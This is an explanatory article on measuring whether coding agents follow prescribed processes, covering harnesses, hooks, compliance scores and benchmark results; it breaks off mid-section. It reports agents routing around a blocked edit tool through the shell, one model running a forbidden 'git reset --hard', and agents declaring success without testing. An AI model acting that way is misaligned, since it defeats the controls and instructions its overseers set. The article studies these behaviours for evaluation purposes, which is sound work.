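# Whether coding agents follow prescribed development processes

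## Coding agents and the ways a process is given to them

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools for reading, editing and running code until it determines that a task is done. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the research system SWE-agent. Earlier coding assistants completed a line or block of code while the programmer typed, whereas an agent can take on a whole task, such as fixing a reported bug, and return a finished change for review. Coding agents moved from research papers into ordinary use during 2025. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched 128,018 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub for traces of agents and estimated that 22 to 29 percent of them had adopted one by February 2026.

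Developers who delegate work to coding agents often specify how the agent should work as well as what it should build. For example, they ask for tests before code, one feature at a time, or no edits until they have approved a plan. A prescribed process is a set of such steps, including their order and stopping points. A departure occurs when the agent skips, adds, merges or reorders a step.

### The agent loop

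A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness (or "scaffold" in some papers), turns some of that text into actions. The harness sends the model a prompt that includes a list of available tools, then scans the reply for a tool call. A tool call is a request, written in a structured format such as JSON, to do something such as read a file or run a command. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again.

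Anthropic's developer documentation gives an example of this loop. The user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The harness sends the model that sentence along with the tool definitions and the system prompt, which contains standing instructions mostly from the coding tool's maker. The model asks to run the project's tests, and the harness runs them and returns the output, which shows three failures. On the second pass, the model requests and receives the contents of the source file auth.ts and its test file. On the third, it requests an edit to auth.ts and another test run, and all three tests now pass. The fourth reply reports the fix in one sentence and contains no tool call, so the loop ends.

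Nobody told this agent to run the tests first or to run them again after the edit. The model produced each step based on the result of the previous one. The harness stopped the run because the last reply contained no tool call, without verifying that the bug was gone. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same behavior in Codex, where a plain message to the user marks the end of the agent's turn. An agent that reports success without running any tests therefore also ends the loop, unless the harness includes a further check.

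The trajectory is the full record of actions, tool results and messages on one task. Each new call to the model includes the trajectory so far, which can contain hundreds of tool calls. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. As the history approaches that limit, the harness replaces older messages with a summary. This step is known as compaction, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive it. An instruction about process that the user typed at the start is therefore surrounded by more and more file contents and error messages, and in a long run it may be lost.

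### Processes that developers prescribe

The usual process for fixing bugs has four phases, which *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) calls navigation, reproduction, patching and validation. The agent finds and reads the relevant code, writes a test that fails because of the bug, edits the code, and then runs that test again along with new ones. A developer might write, "Find the faulty code, write a script that triggers the error, fix it, and show me that the script now runs clean." The harnesses SWE-agent, OpenHands and Trae Agent include some version of this plan in their system prompts. In one run that Liu and colleagues describe, the agent opened nanops.py, wrote and ran a failing test, edited the file, wrote and ran a broader test, edited the file again to handle corner cases, reran the test and submitted. They count this run as compliant despite the second round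 of patching, because the phases first occurred in the right order.

Feature-by-feature development is for larger jobs. For example, a prompt might say, "Build the login page, test it, commit it, and only then start on search." Anthropic describes a harness in which one agent broke a product specification into a list of tasks and another implemented them one feature at a time. In a later version, the coding agent and a grading agent exchanged files before each piece of work until they agreed on what "done" would mean. The order of work can come from a simple list or, as in the research system EvoDev, from a feature map, which is a graph of the features and their dependencies.

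Test-driven development is a human practice that predates coding agents. The programmer writes a failing test for the next small piece of behaviour, writes just enough code to make it pass, and then tidies the code. An agent could be given this process with the instruction "Write the tests for the discount rule, show me that they fail, then implement it." Writing tests first for a new feature resembles the reproduction phase of a bug fix, but the tests must specify behaviour that nobody has built yet, rather than capture an existing fault. The agent therefore needs to know what the discount should be before it writes the code.

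Staged planning requires a person's approval before the agent changes any code, as in the prompt "Read the code and propose a plan. Change nothing until I approve it." Claude Code has a plan mode for this. Anthropic says that in this mode the agent explores the project and proposes a plan without editing the source files. A team can also combine these processes, for instance by approving a plan that lists features and then asking the agent to write the tests for each feature before its code.

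### Where a process can live

A rule such as "run the tests before you commit" can be given to the model in several ways. The simplest is in the user's message, which applies to the current task and is the text most likely to be compacted.

Every item in a Codex prompt has a role, and Bolin lists the roles from highest to lowest priority as system, developer, user and assistant. Claude Code also gives more weight to instructions in the system prompt than to those in project files, according to Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026). Developers can append their own instructions to the system prompt, but the more they add, the less strictly the model follows them, especially where two conflict.

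A context file is a project file, usually AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that the harness loads as standing instructions. AGENTS.md began with Codex, and Robbes and colleagues list Jules, Cursor, Aider and Copilot among the agents that have adopted it. Teams use context files for build commands, coding conventions and ways of working, and often commit them to the repository so that every developer's agent gets the same text. Claude Code inserts the file's contents as a user message after the system prompt, and Anthropic advises keeping each file under 200 lines because longer files reduce adherence.

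For a procedure with many steps, such as a release checklist, Anthropic instead recommends a skill, which is a packaged written procedure. At first, the model receives only the skill's name and a short description. The steps load when the user invokes the skill or the model matches it to the task. This saves space in the context window but adds the risk that the skill doesn't load and the model never receives the steps.

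The last place to put a process is in program code that calls the model. With a development kit such as Anthropic's, a developer can write a program that requests a plan, waits for a signature, requests tests, runs them, and only then requests the implementation. Ordinary program statements set the sequence, and the model receives one stage at a time.

In Claude Code, the choice of place affects what happens to a process during a long session:

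| Place | When the text reaches the model | What happens at compaction |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | When the user sends it | The summary may omit it |
| System prompt | At the start of the session | It stays intact |
| Context file in the project's root folder | At the start of the session | The harness reads the file again |
| Skill | Name and description at the start, the steps on loading | The harness restores loaded skills up to a size limit and drops the oldest first |
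| Program code | One stage at a time, as the program sends it | The program keeps the order |

Some of the best-known early systems defined the process in program code. MetaGPT and ChatDev, two research projects from 2023, gave model instances roles in a simulated software company, such as programmer and tester, and their code passed the work from one role to the next in a fixed order of stages. In later general-purpose agents such as Claude Code and Codex, the model chooses the next step unless someone adds a constraint.

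### Instruction and enforcement

None of the written routes in the table enforces the process. Liu and colleagues describe the plan in a system prompt as "only advisory", and Anthropic says Claude treats context files as "context, not enforced configuration". The model generates each action from everything in its prompt, so the plan is one of many influences on what it does. A step is enforced when a program carries it out or checks it, regardless of what the model produces.

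Putting the rule about running tests before a commit in a context file makes the model more likely to run them. A developer can instead use a hook, a command that the harness runs at a fixed point in the loop. A hook can inspect a tool call before it takes effect, so a developer could write one that recognises an attempt to commit, runs the test suite, and returns a refusal if any test fails. The harness then cancels the commit and passes the model a rejection message instead of a result. Anthropic advises developers to use hooks or permission settings for anything that must not happen, because the model can break a written rule in a long session or an ambiguous situation, or when a file it reads contains malicious instructions.

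Restricting a model's tools can also enforce an approval point. Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, describes a plan mode in OpenDev, an open-source terminal agent, that gives the model only read-only tools. This makes an instruction not to edit yet largely redundant. OpenDev has five layers of control. The wording of the prompt is the only one that relies on the model to comply, and the others are restrictions on which tools the model receives, approval by the user, checks inside the tools, and hooks.

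Enforcement also has gaps, usually just outside what the program checks. Anthropic notes that a model typically tries another approach after a refusal, so if a hook blocks the editing tool but ignores shell commands, the model can still change the file through the shell. Codex confines its own shell tool to a sandbox, a restricted environment, but Bolin points out that tools from outside servers must supply their own guardrails. A program can confirm that a test existed before the code and now passes, but checking whether the test examines anything worthwhile is much harder to automate. Some hooks pass such questions to a model, so the check always runs but its result depends on the model's judgement.

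### Model habits, harness defaults and adaptations

When an agent does something nobody asked for, the cause is often the harness rather than the model. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, separates a model's own abilities from the tools, permissions and workflows that the surrounding system supplies. Anyone judging an agent's working style needs to make the same distinction.

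A coding agent's working habits can come from its harness as well as its model. Claude Code can keep a to-do list only if the harness supplies the tools for it, so its use of lists is not necessarily evidence that Claude models like to work from them. Anthropic now includes these tools automatically only for its older models, up to Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. On newer models, the developer has to switch them on. Claude Code's default instructions also include running tests before declaring work complete. Anthropic warns that a custom output style, a file that changes the agent's general manner, removes these instructions unless the developer sets an option to keep them. If an agent stops testing after such a change, the new prompt may be the reason, even though the model is the same.

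Some tendencies belong to the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, tended to finish its work too early as the history approached the limit of the context window. Anthropic's engineers added resets to their harness that cleared the history and started a fresh agent with written handover notes. Anthropic reports in *Scaling Managed Agents* that the tendency had largely disappeared when the same harness ran Claude Opus 4.5, and that a later harness did without the resets. Since only the model had changed, the older model was the source of the early finishes. Such comparisons need care, because changing the model can also change the prompt. Codex, for example, comes with model-specific instructions, so switching models usually changes some of the harness's instructions as well.

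A departure from the process is an adaptation when the task provides a reason for it. In the repair of auth.ts, the agent skipped the reproduction phase of the four-phase bug-fixing process, because it never wrote a new test that failed on the faulty code. It hardly needed to, as the project already had three failing tests. An agent that reads a vague bug report, edits a file and submits without running anything skips the same phase without such a reason. A list of the phases in each run would show reproduction missing from both, so telling the sensible omission from the careless one requires knowing the task. Even a sensible omission may be unacceptable. A sample context file from Anthropic includes an instruction to use plan mode for any change to the billing code, and a team with a rule like that probably wants its approval step on easy changes too.

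## Measuring whether an agent followed the process

A person who reads a whole trajectory can usually see where the agent left the prescribed process, but the records are long. Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand (2026), in *Graphectory Viewer*, examined 3,973 runs of SWE-agent and OpenHands and found that the raw record of a run averaged 35,664 lines. Researchers therefore automate the reading with a program that either sorts the agent's actions into phases by fixed rules and calculates a score, or gives the trajectory to a second language model with a list of yes-or-no questions.

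### From actions to phases

Rule-based scoring starts with an ordered list of the process's phases. For the usual bug-fixing plan, these are navigation, reproduction, patching and validation (N R P V). A program then labels each action in the trajectory with the letter of its phase, and a formula compares the resulting string with the list.

Choosing the labelling rules takes most of the judgement. Liu and colleagues, who tested how well agents follow this plan, label opening and searching files as navigation and any edit to the application's own code as patching. They label creating or running a new test as reproduction if the agent has not yet edited the application, and as validation if it has. Running tests that the project already had falls outside the plan, which calls for new ones. They label actions such as checking which packages the machine has installed as "general".

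The same command can therefore belong to different phases. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, an earlier paper from the same group (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), describes an algorithm that accounts for this. To build it, two authors and the model GPT-5 independently labelled each type of action, and the two authors then discussed any disagreements. For pytest, which runs Python tests, the algorithm checks whether an edit came earlier. The command "cat" normally displays a file but writes one when used with a redirection symbol, so the algorithm also checks whether the target is a test file. It does not use what the agent wrote about its intentions.

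Rules like these can produce odd results. If an agent fixes the code before writing the reproduction test, the program labels the test as validation and records the reproduction phase as missing rather than late. Adding a temporary print statement to an application file while looking for the bug also counts as patching, so the program labels a reproduction test written after that as validation, even if the agent hasn't tried a fix yet.

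Liu and colleagues compared the program's labels with human ones. They drew 20 trajectories for each of four models and took the first action in each of the four phases, 320 actions in all. Two authors labelled these actions without seeing the program's labels. Agreement among the three sets of labels, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than expected by chance. This is good evidence that the program labels clear cases correctly. But to yield 320 actions, every sampled trajectory must have contained all four phases, and the sample seems to have included no actions that the program had labelled "general". It would therefore not have included any test that the program had wrongly given that label.

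### The plan-compliance score

From the string of letters, Liu and colleagues calculate three fractions and then combine them:

- Phase compliance (PPC) = plan phases that occur at least once ÷ phases in the plan
- Order compliance (POC) = longest increasing subsequence of first occurrences ÷ phases in the plan
- Phase fidelity (PPF) = phases in the plan ÷ distinct phases in the plan and the trajectory together
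- Plan compliance (PC) = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3)

In one reported run, navigation first occurred at step 5, reproduction at step 1, patching at step 8 and validation at step 10. In the plan's order, these steps are 5, 1, 8, 10. The longest increasing subsequence is the longest rising series that can be left by removing numbers without reordering the rest. Removing the 5 leaves 1, 8, 10, which is three of the four numbers, so order compliance is 3/4.

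The last line of the list is a geometric mean, the cube root of the product. For the plan N R P V, four trajectories come out as follows:

| Trajectory | PPC | POC | PPF | PC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four phases in order | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Navigation, then patching, then submission | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 |
| All four phases, but reproduction before navigation | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.91 |
| All four phases in order, plus a run of the project's existing tests | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.93 |

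Liu and colleagues multiply the fractions so that a good result on one cannot make up for a bad result on another. Multiplying only partly prevents this, since an agent that reads, edits and submits without testing anything still gets 0.63.

The formulas count an omitted phase twice, because it lowers both phase compliance and order compliance. A run that skips only reproduction scores 0.83, less than the run in the table that completed every phase but navigated late. Under the labelling rules above, navigation is the only phase of this plan that can come out of order, since a new test before the first edit is always labelled reproduction and a new test after it is always labelled validation. Low order compliance on this plan therefore mostly reflects skipped phases.

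Phase fidelity depends on how many kinds of extra work an agent does, regardless of how often it does each, so running the existing tests once lowers the score as much as running them fifty times. It is doubtful whether running them deserves a penalty. Liu and colleagues call the practice useful, yet it lowered the fidelity scores of two models they tested, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small. A run that scores 0.93 for this reason may well be better engineering than one that scores 1.

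### Repeated revision and features built early

The order score depends only on the first occurrence of each phase, so returning to a phase does not lower it. The researchers allow revisits because a hard bug can take several attempts. As a result, an agent that patches and tests once gets the same score as one that keeps rewriting and retesting its patch for an hour.

Liu, Chen and colleagues describe an agent, running Devstral-small, working on a bug in the web framework Django. The agent edited the file client.py line by line, repeated a failed edit twice, went back to reading, edited a different part of the file and ran its test. In their three-phase scheme, where localisation covers both navigation and reproduction, the sequence is localisation, patching, localisation, patching, validation. This complies with the plan, but it would clearly violate a developer's instruction to "make one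 change, then stop so that I can look at it".

The string also doesn't show when an agent builds a later feature too early. If the user asks for the login page first and the agent writes login and search together, every edit gets the letter P, just as it would if the agent had written login alone.

Loop counts and backtracks can detect the repetition. A loop count is the number of times the agent repeats an action with the same arguments. A backtrack is a move to an earlier phase, such as from validation to patching. If the agent edits a file, runs a test and then makes a reworded edit to the same file, the return to editing is a backtrack but doesn't add to the loop count. Liu, Chen and colleagues also check whether the last action before a backtrack succeeded. They attribute the backtrack to faulty reasoning or tool use if that action failed, and treat it as normal problem-solving if it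 succeeded. But if the agent was told to stop once its tests passed, a backtrack after a passing test would be a failure to follow the process.

Loop counts are only weakly related to plan compliance. Across their runs, Liu and colleagues found a correlation of at most 0.2 between the compliance score and measures such as loop count. Devstral-small followed the prescribed phases and their order closely but had a loop count of 64, compared with 4 for DeepSeek-V3, which often skipped phases. A report on an agent's process therefore needs both kinds of measure.

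Graphs can make individual runs easier to inspect. Jyu and colleagues built a viewer that draws a trajectory as a graph in which repeated actions share one point, so loops are visible. Five participants searched sets of 25 trajectories for features such as a command repeated at least 20 times. They gave 21 correct answers out of 25 with the graph viewer and 2 with SWE-agent's command-line viewer. The comparison somewhat favoured the graph, because everyone used it second and the tasks suited visual search.

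Evaluators can also compare one run with another instead of with a plan. The tool in *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) lines up two trajectories and marks the stretches of actions that occur in only one of them or in a different order. A team could use it to find where a new run diverges from one it considers exemplary. A divergence may be harmless, since two agents can follow the same process but read different files.

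### Checklists and model judges

Many process instructions don't describe a phase. Examples are "load the release skill before you touch the changelog" and "never run git reset --hard" (a command that discards uncommitted work). To check whether an agent followed these, researchers write a list of yes-or-no questions and have a language model, the judge, answer each one from the trajectory.

*OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of this kind with 34 environments, 217 tasks and 7,098 checks, or about 33 per task. Each task comes with a working repository and runs in one of three harnesses (Claude Code, Kilo or Droid). The agent receives instructions from several sources at once, including the system prompt, the user's messages, context files, skills and saved notes from earlier work. The researchers wrote 72 tasks by hand and used a model to expand them to 217.

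The researchers produced the checks by having an agent based on GPT-5.1 attempt each task 16 times and recording everything that passed between harness and model. The recordings include instructions that a user never sees, such as reminders that the harness inserts during a run. GPT-5.1 proposed checks from each recording and merged them into one list per task, which people reviewed. A typical check is whether the agent read a file before explaining it.

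Three models (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) act as judges. Each receives the agent's trajectory and marks each check as a success or a failure, and the benchmark reports the average of their scores. Checks that never applied are excluded. This is fair to an agent that had no occasion to follow a rule, but it also lets an agent avoid failing a check on commit messages by never committing its work.

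### Passing most checks and passing all of them

Ding and colleagues report the share of checks passed, averaged over tasks, and the share of tasks in which the agent passed every check that applied. The eight models in their study, all from around late 2025, passed 80 to 86 percent of individual checks but passed every check in only 10 to 28 percent of tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best result on both measures. MiniMax, an AI company that helped build the benchmark, announced a higher all-checks figure for the same model, 36.2 percent, which would still leave violations in nearly two-thirds of tasks.

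Much of this gap arises because small chances of failure add up over many checks. If an agent has a 95 percent chance of passing each of 33 independent checks, its chance of passing all of them is 0.95^33, or about 18 percent. Such an agent would break at least one rule in most tasks, even though its pass rate on each rule sounds high.

Opus 4.5 passed 86 percent of the individual checks in OctoBench, and it passed every check in more than a quarter of tasks. If the checks were independent, it would have had a perfect run in fewer than one task in a hundred. The checks are clearly not independent, and its failures must be concentrated in certain tasks. This is better for a team than the average suggests, provided the team can work out which kinds of task go wrong.

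Results vary widely by type of instruction. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 passed all checks that came from skills in 58 percent of the tasks that had them. MiniMax-M2.1, second in the overall ranking, did so in 12 percent, although both models passed all the checks on saved notes in 98 percent of cases. The skill checks cover whether the agent loaded the right skill and followed its workflow, so they come closest to measuring whether an agent followed a prescribed process. Most of the benchmark is less relevant to that question, since about 79 percent of all checks concern formats, styles and policies, and only 2 percent concern adding or running tests.

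Results also vary by harness. Opus 4.5 passed every check in 20 percent of tasks in Kilo, 28 percent in Claude Code and 40 percent in Droid. These numbers don't isolate the effect of the harness, because the mix of instructions also differs and only the Claude Code tasks include skills.

Newer models still break many of the constraints they are given. *MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on projects that unfold over about seven user messages, with about 13 constraints per message. The best model, GLM-5.2, broke about 20 percent of the constraints, and most models met all the constraints in fewer than 10 percent of turns.

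### When instructions conflict

The main OctoBench tasks contain no contradictory instructions, so that each check has one right answer. In each of 32 separate tasks, Ding and colleagues planted one contradiction between two sources of instructions and had a judge determine which source the agent followed.

When instructions conflicted, agents usually followed the system prompt or the user over project files such as CLAUDE.md. Depending on the model, they followed the system prompt over the project file in 61 to 94 percent of cases, and the user over the project file in 67 to 96 percent. The models showed no common pattern when the user and the system prompt conflicted, following the system prompt in 36 to 60 percent of cases. The stakes also mattered. When the system prompt forbade "git reset --hard" and the user asked for it, six of the eight models never ran the command. ChatGLM-4.6 always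 did. In one run it first checked the state of the repository and suggested backups, which could look like caution to a judge that doesn't check whether the forbidden command was run.

The 32 tasks are divided among three kinds of conflict, so each percentage is based on few runs. Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) ran a similarly small pilot in *Harness-IF*, with four conflicts and nine models. Overall, the models gave system prompts, project files and user instructions precedence over tool and skill descriptions.

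Conflicting instructions also complicate scoring. If a context file requires a plan before any edit and the user writes "just fix it quickly", an agent that edits at once follows the user's instruction but not the file's. Scoring the run against the file alone would count this simply as a failure. The scorer needs to see everything the agent read, including the system prompt and any reminders from the harness.

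### How far to trust a judge

Two human experts marked about 200 OctoBench checks, and Ding and colleagues compared their answers with the judge model's. The experts agreed with each other on 91 percent of the checks. One agreed with the judge on 79 percent and the other on 84 percent, an average of 81.5, so an expert and the judge disagreed on roughly one check in five. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.81 between the experts and 0.63 between expert and judge.

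Errors of this kind do the most damage to the all-checks score. If an agent satisfies all 33 checks but the judge has a 2 percent chance of wrongly failing each one, the run will be scored as perfect only about half the time. Faulty checks have the same effect. In a human audit, more than 95 percent of the checks were clear, grounded in the task and free of overlap, but a list of 33 could still include one that was not. The faulty ones clustered among the checks on skills and tool definitions, where multi-step workflows make it easy to combine two requirements in one question.

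Changing the judge affected the models' scores more than their ranking. No model moved by more than one place, and the judges did not favour themselves. But the all-checks figure for Opus 4.5 ranged from 26 percent with Gemini 3 Pro as judge to 31 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model judge is therefore safer for comparing two agents on the same checklist than for deciding whether an agent is compliant enough to use.

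Liu and colleagues avoid model judges because they consider them costly and potentially unstable, and use rules instead. Rules give the same answer every time, and anyone can look up why. Wen and colleagues use scripts for checks with a definite answer, such as an exact number of lines, and a model judge for questions about how several steps are coordinated. The judge can open the repository and run commands. The scripts can also contain model errors, because Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them.

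### Compliance and coincidence

A perfect score from rule-based checks or a judge shows that the agent's work matched the process, but not that the instruction had any effect, because the agent might have worked that way without it. For example, if a model always runs the tests before it finishes, an instruction to run them will seem to work even though it changes nothing.

Huang and colleagues designed *Harness-IF* around this problem. They ran tasks with a rule withheld to see what models did by default, and used their own judgement where those runs were inconclusive. They calculated a separate score, against-prior accuracy, from only the rules that go against the models' defaults. Twelve models followed 72 to 86 percent of all rules, but 66 to 79 percent of the rules that went against their defaults. Every model scored lower on those rules, by 5.8 points on average.

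The difference is modest, and the underlying verdicts carry the usual uncertainty because a GPT-5.2 judge contributed to 87 percent of them. But the difference was in the same direction for all twelve models. The same caution applies to plan compliance, since agents go through some of the four bug-fixing phases even without a plan. A team that wants to know whether its instruction works should score some runs without the instruction.

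### Matching the measure to the process

The plan-compliance score suits the kind of process it was designed for, a short series of distinct phases in which returning to an earlier phase is acceptable. It is practical for thousands of runs and good at revealing skipped phases. Its false alarms come mainly from useful extra work and sensible omissions. Its misses come mainly from repetition and from steps that an agent performs in name only, such as a reproduction test that examines the wrong thing but is still labeled R.

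Staged planning needs a stricter measure. If the phases are navigation, proposal, approval and patching, an agent that edits the code before the user has approved still scores 0.91, because all four phases occur and three are in order. Yet the agent broke the only rule that mattered. A better measure is a single test of whether any edit came before the approval. This test is reliable only if the program also recognises edits made through the shell.

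When the process requires working feature by feature, the letter for each step has to identify the feature as well as the phase. Suppose the agent is supposed to patch and validate login, then patch and validate search. If it writes both features before testing either, its order compliance is 0.75, whereas letters for the phase alone would show nothing wrong. Adding features makes the steps harder to label, because many edits touch files that several features share. A program that assigns edits to features by file name will wrongly flag some agents and miss violations by others.

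Test-driven development requires the same order of steps in every cycle, but the plan-compliance score only measures the order in the first cycle. An agent could write one test, make it pass, then add nine functions without any tests, and still get a perfect order score. The order therefore has to be checked once per cycle. Scripts can do this afterward by reading a project's commits, though they can't detect what happened between two commits. A verifier in the harness can check the order while the agent is still working.

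Some requirements depend on meaning, such as whether a test captures the reported bug or whether a plan covers the risky parts of a change. Assessing these requires a judge, and the main protection against the judge's errors is to make each verdict easy to check. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents, requires its judge to give an event number from the trajectory and evidence for every finding, so a reviewer can go straight to that event. The benchmark also fails the judged part of a run if any finding fails, however minor. That is reasonable in a regulated business, but on a list of 33 checks it would make almost every coding agent look non-compliant. A software team would do better to mark the few checks that must never fail and report those separately.

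## Comparing an agent's work with and without a plan

A compliance score doesn't show whether the plan helped, because an agent can comply with a plan that makes its work worse. To find out what a plan contributes, an evaluator has to run the same agent on the same tasks with the plan, without it, and with altered versions of it, keeping everything else fixed.

Liu and colleagues, whose phase labels and compliance score appear in the previous section, ran this experiment on bug fixing. They used one harness, SWE-agent, with four models: GPT-5 mini, a closed model from OpenAI; DeepSeek-R1, an open model that reasons at length before it answers; DeepSeek-V3, an open general-purpose model; and Devstral-small, a 24-billion-parameter coding model. Most of the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports, or issues, from open-source Python projects. An issue counts as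 resolved if the agent's patch passes hidden tests, and the resolution rate is the share of issues resolved.

### Eight versions of one prompt

The settings differed only in the plan that the model received:

| Setting | Phases in the plan |
|---|---|
| Standard plan | Navigation, reproduction, patching, validation |
| No plan | None |
| No reproduction | Navigation, patching, validation |
| No validation | Navigation, reproduction, patching |
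| Regression tests added | The project's existing tests, then the standard plan, then the existing tests again |
| Summary added | The standard plan, then a summary of the changes |
| Reordered | Navigation, patching, reproduction, validation |
| Reminders | The standard plan, repeated every five steps |

In the no-plan setting, the agent still received the issue and an instruction to change the code to meet the description, but no steps to follow. A later section covers the results of the reminders, along with other corrections made during a run.

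Plans of this kind are often loosely worded. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reproduces a prompt, inspired by SWE-agent's, which suggests that exploring the project "might be a good idea". The next steps tell the agent to write and run a script that reproduces the error, and then to edit the source code. An agent that skips a suggested step has arguably not disobeyed the prompt, but a phase-based score would still count the phase as missing.

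The experiment produced 21,120 trajectories by running each of four models ten times on 528 issues (497 from SWE-bench Verified and 31 from a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro). Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times and each of the other seven settings once, which affects how reliable some of the results are.

Anyone who wants to repeat the comparison can start from the files published in Intelligent CAT Lab's *Evaluating Plan Compliance in Autonomous Programming Agents*. They include a configuration file for each plan setting, the exact version of SWE-agent, the raw trajectories from an earlier round of 16,991 runs, and the scoring scripts. Testing another model mostly means running it with each configuration file.

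### How each model departed from the standard plan

Devstral-small nearly always went through the four phases in order, but it also did a lot of work outside the plan, which lowered its overall score. GPT-5 mini did extra work too, and it usually skipped reproduction. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan, with a phase fidelity of 0.99, but it often skipped phases or wrote a reproduction test before looking at the code. DeepSeek-R1 had the same two problems and the lowest compliance of the four models.

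Devstral-small averaged 86 distinct actions per run, compared with 38 for GPT-5 mini, 15 for DeepSeek-V3 and 14 for DeepSeek-R1. Fourteen actions leave little room for finding a bug, reproducing it, fixing it and testing the fix.

Since all four models worked in the same harness with the same prompt, these differences must come mostly from the models. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) gives an example from two SWE-agent runs on a Django bug with a one-line fix. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the agent read the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit and checked it several times. With GPT-4, the agent found the right file, then edited it repeatedly, producing 28 syntax errors, and never ran the project's test suite. The runs took 37 and 36 actions.

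### Why compliant runs are not always the successful ones

If following the plan helps, resolved runs should be more compliant than unresolved ones. Liu and colleagues found strong evidence of this difference for Devstral-small (p = 0.00001) and weaker evidence for DeepSeek-R1 (p = 0.032). Resolved runs were also more compliant for DeepSeek-V3 (p = 0.60) and slightly less compliant for GPT-5 mini (p = 0.285), but both differences could easily be due to chance.

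Task difficulty may explain the result for GPT-5 mini. On easier issues, where the bug report often identifies where the fault is, it tended to go straight from reading to patching. On harder issues it followed the plan more closely. Suppose a model resolves 80 percent of easy issues, where it skips reproduction, and 40 percent of hard issues, where it follows the whole plan. Its compliant runs will fail more often than its other runs, even if the plan raised its success on hard issues from 30 percent to 40.

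Difficulty can also skew the correlation in the other direction. A run that breaks down before the agent has patched anything scores low on compliance and leaves the issue unresolved. Non-compliance then looks harmful, even though the breakdown caused both the low compliance and the failure. DeepSeek-R1 had many runs of this kind in some of the altered settings, so its correlation under the standard plan may also be misleading.

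Comparing different agents on the same issue removes the effect of difficulty. Mehtiyev and Assunção did this with 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified, where 416 of the 500 issues had both successes and failures. Within a single issue, longer runs tended to succeed more often, whereas earlier studies had associated long runs with failure. Agents that gathered more context before editing and put more effort into validation also succeeded more often, which supports two of the phases in the standard plan.

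Comparing attempts at the same issue still means comparing different agents. A stronger model may test more and also write better patches, without the testing causing the better patches. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that the choice of model was the main influence on both behaviour and outcome. To isolate the plan's effect, the evaluator has to keep the model and the issue fixed and change only the plan.

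### What happens without a plan

When Liu and colleagues removed the plan, Devstral-small still mostly navigated the code, reproduced the issue, wrote a patch and validated it, with some other work in between. GPT-5 mini followed a similar workflow but often skipped reproduction. Much of these two models' apparent compliance is therefore behavior they show even without a plan. The DeepSeek models had a much shorter routine. They usually read some code, edited it and submitted, leaving out the reproduction test or the validation.

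All four models resolved fewer issues without the plan. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, whose usual process already resembled the plan. It was larger for the DeepSeek models, and largest for DeepSeek-R1. The issues that a model resolved only with the plan were mostly of medium difficulty. This makes sense, since easy bugs need little planning and agents fail to fix the hardest ones with or without a plan.

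Oddly, DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least, yet its results worsened most without it. Liu and colleagues suggest that a plan can improve individual steps even when the agent doesn't complete every phase. Without the plan, the DeepSeek models' runs became shorter and they settled on a patch too soon. This explanation is plausible, and it would mean that a low compliance score doesn't prove a plan useless. However, DeepSeek-R1 did worse after several changes to its prompt, so the DeepSeek-V3 result is better evidence.

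### Issues that only the no-plan runs resolved

Each model also resolved some issues without the plan that it had missed with it. On their face, these are cases in which the plan got in the way. Most of them disappear once the repeated runs of the standard plan are taken into account:

| Model | Resolved without the plan but not with it | Still in this group after three standard runs | Issues with mixed outcomes in the three standard runs |
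|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | 4 | 174 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11 | 7 | 210 |
| Devstral-small | 28 | 16 | 189 |
| GPT-5 mini | 34 | 4 | 96 |

The last column shows how often each agent resolved an issue in some runs and failed it in others with the same instructions. This happened on 210 of the 497 issues (42 percent) for DeepSeek-R1 and on 19 percent for GPT-5 mini, the most consistent of the four.

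Over three standard runs, GPT-5 mini had mixed outcomes on 96 issues. Two of the three possible pairs of runs disagree on each such issue, so a pair of runs disagreed on 64 issues on average. If neither run was better overall, each resolved about 32 issues that the other missed. The no-plan run resolved 34 issues that the standard run missed, so repeating the standard plan would have produced about as many new solutions.

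Thirty-one cases remain across the four models, and chance may explain some of these too. If an agent has a 20 percent chance of resolving an issue with or without a plan, the chance that it fails three standard runs and then succeeds in a single no-plan run is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or about 10 percent. A benchmark with many such issues will produce several cases where the no-plan setting seems better only by chance. Running both settings three times would have given a fairer count.

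Liu and colleagues nevertheless found a consistent pattern when they read these trajectories. With the plan, the model wrote an incorrect reproduction test and then repeatedly tried to make its patch pass that test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. They suspect that the models may sometimes have remembered the fix from their training data, since the projects and their bug fixes are public. In those cases, the instruction to reproduce the bug would have led the model away from a fix it already knew. But a faulty test can mislead any agent that uses it to judge a patch, whether or not the agent remembers the fix.

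### Plans with a phase missing

The two reduced plans omitted reproduction or validation but kept the other phases. An agent that carries out the omitted phase anyway lowers its phase fidelity.

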